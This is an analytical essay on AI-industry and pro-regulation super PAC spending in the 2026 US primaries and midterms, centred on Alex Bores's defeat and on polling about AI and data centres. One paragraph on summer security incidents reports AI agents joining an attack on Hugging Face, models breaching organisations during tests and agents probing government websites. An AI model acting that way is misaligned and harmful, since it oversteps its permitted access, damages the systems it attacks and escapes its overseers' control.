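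Suppose that sponsoring an AI bill is worth 1 to a legislator and keeping her seat is worth 20. If an attack would raise her chance of losing the seat by 10 percentage points, her expected loss from it would be 2, so she should drop the bill only if she thinks an attack is more likely than not. A group that favours AI rules can weaken the threat by promising to help her. If its money would cut the increase to 4 percentage points, her expected loss would fall to 0.8, and she should sponsor the bill even if she is sure to be attacked. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the pro-regulation network Public First, made such a promise in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026): "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

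Removing Brown was useful to the crypto industry in itself because he chaired the Senate committee that handled crypto bills. Bores would have been a newcomer among 435 House members, so spending $8 million to keep him out made sense mainly as a warning.

### Why primaries are the cheapest place to spend

Most voters in a general election choose by party. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections was zero. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

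Turnout is also lower in primaries, so each vote gained counts for more, and in a safe district the primary winner is almost certain to take the seat. Outside groups face less competition too, because the parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums in primaries, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) points out. The industry network Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money would do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

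The effects of advertising don't last, however. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to vary at random when and how heavily it advertised in different media markets. Television ads raised his support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A group with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to spend it shortly before the vote.

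None of these experiments tested a multimillion-dollar super PAC campaign, and a candidate with that kind of backing can still lose a primary badly. In 2022 a super PAC funded mostly by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who had researched AI and pandemic risks, in an Oregon Democratic primary. Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner.

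### The two networks

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). In practice it wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Its lead super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big for races involving Democrats and American Mission for those involving Republicans. A linked non-profit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. One of the network's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

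Carson founded Public First in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. It wants safety standards and transparency rules for AI developers, and wants states to remain free to set their own, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). A non-profit, Public First Action, heads this network and funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both.

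Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. HR NEWS (2026), relaying an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the company barred the group from spending the money on elections. The gift can still free other donors' money for candidates by paying for the group's other work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and several Anthropic employees gave between $250,000 and $1 million each (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026)).

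Public First is less open about its donors than its rival, Leading the Future. About three-quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came from Public First Action, which has named no large donor except Anthropic. Leading the Future's lead committee has to name everyone who gives it more than $200. Voters could find out who had paid for most of the advertising against Bores, but they could not find out who had paid for much of the advertising supporting him.

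Press reports give very different totals for both networks, mainly because they count different things.

| Network | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.1 million | Contributions to the lead super PAC in 2025, from its federal filing |
| | $75.1 million | Contributions to the same committee over the whole election cycle |
| | $125 million | The network's own figure for money raised in 2025 |
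| | $37.3 million | Spending on ads and mailings for or against federal candidates, from federal filings |
| | At least $54 million | Bloomberg's figure for spending on the midterms |
| Public First | $80 million | The network's own figure for money raised by the end of June 2026 |
| | $26.4 million | The two party-specific super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates, from federal filings |
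| | More than $63 million | The network's own figure for spending on the midterms |

The $125 million probably includes pledges. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave another $25 million in February 2026, and the network expected a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which never came. Those two sums would explain two-thirds of the gap between $50 million and $125 million. Gifts to the non-profit, which the filing doesn't cover, may explain some of the rest.

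Public First's $63 million may similarly include issue advertising, staff and grants to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Some differences between reports are mistakes or disagreements. Scripps News says half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing after its first $20 million.

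### The RAISE Act and the choice of target

Bores studied computer science and represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

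Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill's text with the wording of California's SB 53, and signed a compromise in December. The compromise dropped the ban on release and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's law remained stricter than California's in a few respects, including the 72-hour deadline.

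Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill but before Hochul had signed it. He was a natural choice because he had written one of the strictest state AI bills and was running for Congress. He was also likely to lose, with bettors on the prediction market Kalshi giving him a 10% chance at the time. A group that wants to look powerful has good reason to target a candidate who will probably lose anyway, because it can still claim credit for the defeat.

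### The campaign

The seat was open because Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress. He endorsed Micah Lasher, an Assembly member who had once worked for him. Lasher was also endorsed by Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy, and by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Other candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticising Donald Trump.

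Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, and for accepting donations from its employees. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its immigration enforcement work. HR NEWS lists Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, among Leading the Future's donors, so the network probably chose the subject to turn Manhattan Democrats against Bores, not because it disapproved of the company. His AI law was a less effective subject for that purpose. In an NBC News poll that March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so advertisements about the law might have helped him.

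Both networks mostly avoided AI in their advertisements and focused on subjects such as immigration, Trump and health care (Particle.news, *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*, 2026). American Mission's first advertisement of the campaign supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about American technology investment (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

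Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $13 million for him, and Bloomberg put the total for the whole Public First network at $15 million. Two smaller super PACs also supported him. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million, even though Ripple is a major funder of Fairshake. AI workers and people linked to effective altruism backed Dream NYC, which spent $2.5 million. AI company employees also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. A campaign can buy more television advertising per dollar than a super PAC can, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election.

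Some of the support for Bores looked like astroturf. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting him, and evidence suggesting they were connected to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment (The Verge Today (2026)).

In March Public First and Leading the Future each released a poll of the race, and only Public First's showed Bores ahead (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). An independent poll in April put him nine points behind. The May polls had the two leading candidates within four points, and some had Bores ahead. On 23 June Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg was third with about 11%.

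### What the defeat shows

Outside spending for and against Bores was almost equal. He had $19 million in his favour and faced about $18 million, made up of $8.2 million from Think Big and about $10 million that a super PAC with Bloomberg's backing spent supporting Lasher. The race is often described as one in which the AI safety side spent more than twice as much as the industry and still lost, but that comparison leaves out the Bloomberg-backed super PAC. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman.

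Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that it had spent $3.9 million on Bores by 9 June, so it spent roughly 70% of its total in the last two weeks. The Texas experiment suggests that this timing was sensible. But Bores finished four points behind, no better than in the least favourable of the May polls. The late money may have prevented a bigger defeat, perhaps by offsetting Think Big's own late advertisements, but it did not visibly improve his position.

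Some people think Leading the Future's attack on Bores helped him by making him famous. Between November and the day before the June vote, bettors on Kalshi raised his chance of winning from 10% to 31%. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, because bettors gave up on the other candidates, but he went from being about six times as likely to win as Bores to about twice as likely. Bores clearly became a stronger candidate after the attack began. But the attack also brought in donors who wanted to defend him, and nobody can separate the effect of their money from that of the publicity.

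The voters chose a candidate who supported AI regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher said that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved. He supported a national pause in building data centres, limits on government surveillance with AI, and insurance for lost wages. Bores had gone further on the most powerful models, proposing mandatory independent testing and a possible kill switch. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, therefore goes a little too far in writing that Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda as Bores.

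Both networks failed to get what they most wanted. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but he lost to a candidate who also wants AI rules. Public First could not show that writing an AI law helps a politician win. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, told Rogelberg that AI was not yet a top priority for voters. In one survey it ranked 29th of 39 issues. Bores's defeat fits that view, but the primary was a poor test of it because all the leading candidates were Democrats and the two strongest both favoured AI rules.

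### Other primaries

In June, Kovacevich said that the New York primary was the only race so far where the two networks had fought each other. Miller and colleagues later described several contested primaries, but in each of their two examples they report spending by only one network. Almost all the evidence about what happens when the networks oppose each other therefore comes from one race.

One of those examples is North Carolina's 4th District, where a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She beat Nida Allam, whom Senator Bernie Sanders supported, by just over 1,000 votes, according to Salisbury CND's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026). The article, which repeats an appeal by critics of the super PAC, says that the money "almost surely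 decided the race". The margin was small enough that the money could have decided it, as could anything else that moved a few hundred votes, such as Foushee's incumbency.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). The group spent $1.4 million in Texas on four Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff (Fox News), and $1.1 million in Georgia helping two Republicans win. It spent more than $1 million in Illinois on Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who won a crowded Democratic primary. But a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other candidate, so her victory is hard to credit to AI money.

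Kovacevich also pointed out that these super PACs usually support sitting members of Congress, who nearly always win. A long list of victories is therefore weak evidence that the super PACs influence voters. Supporting these members may still help the network gain access to them later.

In Florida, both networks backed the same Republican, Byron Donalds, for governor. Leading the Future provided more than $2 million for advertisements supporting him. Public First ran advertisements citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

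### Whether the attack deterred anyone

The attack did not make Bores himself more cautious. In April 2026, while Leading the Future was campaigning against him, he proposed taxing AI use and shares in leading AI companies to fund direct payments to the public.

The best evidence for deterrence is that Hochul signed a weakened RAISE Act about a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But AI companies had lobbied her privately against the original bill, and Trump had just signed his executive order against state AI laws. She also had a ready-made compromise in SB 53, which several large developers had accepted. Any of these could explain her decision without the threat to Bores.

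Other legislators continued to pursue AI legislation. California enacted its auditing laws, Connecticut passed a broad AI law, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act three weeks after Bores lost. Colorado softened its AI Act, but the lawsuits and the governor's doubts could also explain this.

Leading the Future also failed to follow up its threat. Its filings show $8.2 million of spending against candidates, all of it against Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Two other legislators who wrote major state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, ran for Congress in 2026 without being targeted this way, and both won in November. If the legislator in the earlier example therefore put her own chance of being attacked at one in three, that would be too low to make her drop the bill. The network may have judged that Wiener was too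 well known in San Francisco to beat, and that losing to him would hurt its reputation more than leaving him alone.

Supporters of regulation copied the method, so politicians now have to consider attacks from either side. The super PAC Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, spent heavily against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost his seat.

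The candidates Leading the Future supported provide mixed evidence of its influence. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's position, though he may have held that view already. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million of support, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids", as NDTV Profit reports. Leading the Future also says that it wants federal guardrails, so only a vote on whether to override stricter state laws would show whether McAdams sides with the network.

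The attack on Bores could still be deterring other legislators from writing AI bills, but a decision not to write a bill leaves no record. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing state legislators who plan to run for Congress, and so have the most to fear from a super PAC, with colleagues who don't. If only the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025, the attack would be a plausible cause. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

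## AI in the November 2026 midterm elections

The super PACs mostly kept AI out of their primary advertisements, but by the autumn many candidates were campaigning on it. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, and campaigners for regulation argued that this concern had helped the Democrats. It may have helped them in some close races, but far more voters seem to have chosen a candidate because of prices or President Trump than because of AI.

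### How a popular position can lose votes

Suppose a candidate is deciding whether to support AI regulation. Of every 100 voters in her district, 70 favour it, 10 oppose it and 20 have no view. Only 1 of the 70 cares enough about the issue to switch to her, but 3 of the 10 would abandon her over it. If she supports regulation, she loses two votes on balance. If 6 of the 70 would switch, she gains three. An ordinary opinion poll would show 70% support in both cases, so she could not decide from the poll alone.

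The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, showed how much a minority can achieve by voting on one issue. It wanted to ban the sale of alcohol and was funded mainly by churchgoers' pledges, with larger gifts from businessmen such as John D. Rockefeller. An older group, the Prohibition Party, had run its own candidates and nearly always lost. The League instead asked its supporters to vote for whichever Republican or Democrat would vote "dry" in the legislature, even if he drank. In a close race, a few per cent of voters willing to cross party lines could decide the winner.

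Myron Herrick, Ohio's Republican governor, weakened a League bill that would have let neighbourhoods vote to close their saloons. The League campaigned against him in 1905 and he lost. The other Republicans running for statewide office won, so politicians could see that he had not lost because of a general swing against the party. In December 1917 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment banning alcohol, and they ratified it 13 months later. The League also had some luck, since a new income tax had made the government less dependent on taxing drink, and the war with Germany had turned people against brewers with German names.

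Supporters of AI regulation have no bloc of voters comparable to the League's. The League could use thousands of churches to tell its supporters how each legislator had voted. Like the League, the AI super PACs reward and punish politicians from both parties, but they do so by spending money on advertising.

### Opinion before the election

Americans were already wary of AI in 2025. In June, half of the adults polled by Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In March 2026, 57% of voters polled by NBC News said its risks outweighed its benefits.

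Opposition to data centres was stronger, perhaps because pollsters asked about people's own communities. In a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% were opposed, including 52% of Republicans. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report 76% from NBC's exit poll. Opposition appears to have dipped slightly and then risen, but the rise may not reflect any change of mind, because the exit poll covered only voters and the earlier surveys covered adults in general.

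In a survey that ended on 4 October, Pew asked a question closer to the choice that voters face. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area, and 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them, which leaves about two in five with no feeling either way.

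Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that the share of Americans naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%, still a minority. The increase is better evidence of AI's growing salience than any of the figures above, since people can dislike data centres without wanting politicians to prioritise AI.

Several security incidents that summer gave people new reasons to worry. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites. NDTV Profit lists the data centre boom and hacks that used AI among the reasons concern grew during the year.

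The incidents cannot have started the backlash against data centres, because Gallup found seven in ten people already opposed two months before the first incident. They don't seem to have dominated people's thinking afterwards either. In August, the researchers asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. These figures probably understate fear of AI itself, because a question about data centres draws answers about water and noise. To measure the incidents' effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after the July attack.

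### Why 56% called it a crucial or major factor

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Other reports say the question also covered AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the combined 56% to mean that data centres were a top issue for most voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. CBS and NBC have long shared an exit poll, so the two figures are probably the same result.

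Asking about one issue at a time makes it look more important than it is. A voter gives up nothing by calling an issue crucial, and may not want to seem indifferent to something that has been in the news for months. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about a quarter called AI crucial, while about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half called government corruption crucial. Many voters must have called several issues crucial, and most of those issues cannot have decided their vote.

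AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. In a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The AP poll also asked for the single most important issue facing the country, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the two most common answers. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters.

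| Poll | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate the issue by itself | 23% called it crucial and 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate each issue by itself | About 25% called AI crucial |
| AP Voter Poll | Name the most important issue | Economy about 40%, state of democracy about 30% |
| Cygnal | Say what drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| Punchbowl News (congressional staff) | Predict voters' top three issues | AI and data centres 6%, cost of living 93% |

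Asking voters to choose a single issue can also understate AI's importance. Someone who blames a data centre for her electricity bill, or expects AI to take her job, may reasonably choose the economy. Democratic candidates encouraged voters to make this connection. Lori Lodes, who runs the progressive-backed campaign group Climate Power, told reporters that data centres had "really defined affordability" for people. AI was therefore probably decisive for more than 1% of voters, but the share is much closer to 1% than to 56%.

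Buchanan works for Republicans, who would rather not believe that their support for AI cost them votes. But Navigator, which favours the other side, got a compatible result from 3,000 midterm voters. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) names inflation and the cost of living as the top motive and lists healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran as other important ones, but does not highlight AI. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that voters agreed with the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin, but that measures their opinion, not how much the issue mattered to them.

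The same caution applies to a Hart Research poll that Climate Power publicised after the election. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that the poll found battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points, but a party can have a large lead on an issue that few people vote on.

### What the AI groups' money bought

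Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with support from Public First. Wiener's San Francisco district was certain to elect a Democrat. Rutinel's victory was harder, because he had to beat a sitting Republican, Gabe Evans, and he had made his work on AI central to his campaign, according to Miller and colleagues. But Evans won the seat in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so almost any Democrat would have had a good chance of beating him in 2026.

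NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59%), compared with 41 of the 48 backed by its rival, Leading the Future (85%). News organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so its total could rise to 43.

As in the primaries, a high success rate probably reflects a network's choice of candidates more than its influence. Suppose that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 35% chance. Leading the Future could then expect about 42 winners even if its advertisements had no effect. It did spend mostly on safe seats. By late October, only 31% of the $7.4 million it had spent on general election races had gone to competitive ones, according to an analysis by The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS. Public First had spent $1.1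 million on the general election. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending over the whole campaign had gone to contested general election races.

Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* recounts how Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races. Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each received more than $500,000 from its Republican arm and lost to Democrats. These defeats are weak evidence of how well its advertising works, because it was a very bad year for Republicans.

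Its most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who wanted greater protection for children online. In her advertisements, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre plans than about living costs. Estimates of how much AI money supported Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The highest includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. The money was well enough known for Andrews's side to use it against Graham, so it may have hurt her as well as helped her.

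The Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, and both lost. The national swing to the Democrats could explain Flint's defeat but not that of Gomez, a Democrat in a heavily Democratic district. However, Gomez had looked vulnerable before anyone attacked him over AI, since he had beaten another Democrat by less than three points in 2022.

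Some of the industry's donors seem to have decided that the campaign was not worth the damage to reputation. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, distanced himself from the group in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Both networks spent far less than the largest spenders. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $166 million on the elections. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

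### Testing AI against other explanations

The Democrats would probably have won easily without AI as an issue. In early October Trump's approval rating was 30%, the lowest of his second term, and 44% of registered voters told Kiley and colleagues that their vote would be a vote against him. Consumer prices had risen by 3.7% in a year, and about two-thirds of voters in the AP poll thought his policies had made the economy worse. Democrats led the House race by eight points among registered voters, a shift of more than ten points from 2024, when Republicans won the national House vote by between two and three points.

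Cygnal's 1% gives a rough idea of how much of that shift AI could explain. If AI was decisive for 1% of voters, and all of them would otherwise have voted Republican, it moved the national margin by two points, because each switch takes a vote from the Republican and gives one to the Democrat. The real effect must have been smaller, since many people who worry about AI were already Democrats. If the true share was 2% or 3%, AI could still have decided a few close races.

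Several commentators made much stronger claims about AI's role in the elections. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, for example, told Reuters that they looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The same article mentions a poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

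Newsweek scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the day after the election were boosters. This would be evidence that being a booster hurt Republicans only if boosters made up a smaller share of those who kept their seats. Republicans scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centres, so nearly any list of defeated Republicans would include many data-centre supporters.

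The August survey allowed a more careful analysis. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics, so the association does not simply reflect Democrats' dislike of data centres. But Trump was loudly praising data centres at the time, so people who had turned against him over prices may have turned against data centres too. A single survey cannot show which came first, and this one measured voting intentions three months before the election.

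CBS's exit poll suggests that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. They are like the 70 in the earlier example who hold an opinion but would not switch their vote because of it. Where a local measure was on the ballot, Republicans could reject data centres without abandoning their party. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that support for these measures differed little between Democratic and Republican areas.

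A better test would be whether candidates who campaigned on the issue did better than others in their party, which is the comparison that made Herrick's defeat so persuasive. The best-known examples from 2026 don't clearly pass it. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centres and won. But Brown had lost his previous race by less than four points, so the national shift alone would have been enough to elect him. Gina Hinojosa made data centres a central issue in her campaign for governor of Texas, but other Texas Democrats also won statewide, and inflation clearly helped them. Among the fifth of Texas voters who said inflation had caused them severe hardship, about three-quarters backed the Democrat James Talarico for the Senate.

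South Carolina swung more than 18 points against the Republicans between 2024 and 2026, much further than the country as a whole, so factors specific to the race may have contributed, possibly including the "Data Center Darline" advertisements. But the Republican collapse in the region extended beyond one candidate, since Mississippi, which Trump had won by about 23 points, was still too close to call several days after the election.

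### What politicians concluded

Politicians had shifted their positions on data centres before the election. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted his state to be the "epicenter" of AI development, but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only", and Abbott lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also grew more sceptical of data centres and won another term. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. That warning deserves more weight than most claims made after the election, because the committee wanted Husted to win and had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

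These politicians may have overestimated how many votes were at stake, but the effect on the industry is much the same. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group supported by foundations, thinks that members of Congress will now fear angering voters more than they fear industry spending. Leading the Future had hoped to teach them the opposite by attacking Alex Bores.

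Cygnal's survey also shows why a Democrat might act on AI without believing that the issue won the election. When asked which industries the party should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who chose a candidate for other reasons may still be pleased if she regulates AI.

Democrats disagree about AI policy. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said the new majority must make protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Days before the election, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. Bernie Sanders treated the local votes as another reason for a national ban on new data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes such a ban. Andrew Mamo,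 who advised several Democratic campaigns, also thinks a national ban would be a mistake, because some places want the investment. Representative Valerie Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to seek federal standards for transparency and accountability.

Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would need to plant new forests to replace the paper. His promise is the easiest to keep because the majority party controls the committees, which can demand documents and call executives to testify without 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature. Democrats will therefore probably investigate AI companies well before they can pass a law to regulate them.
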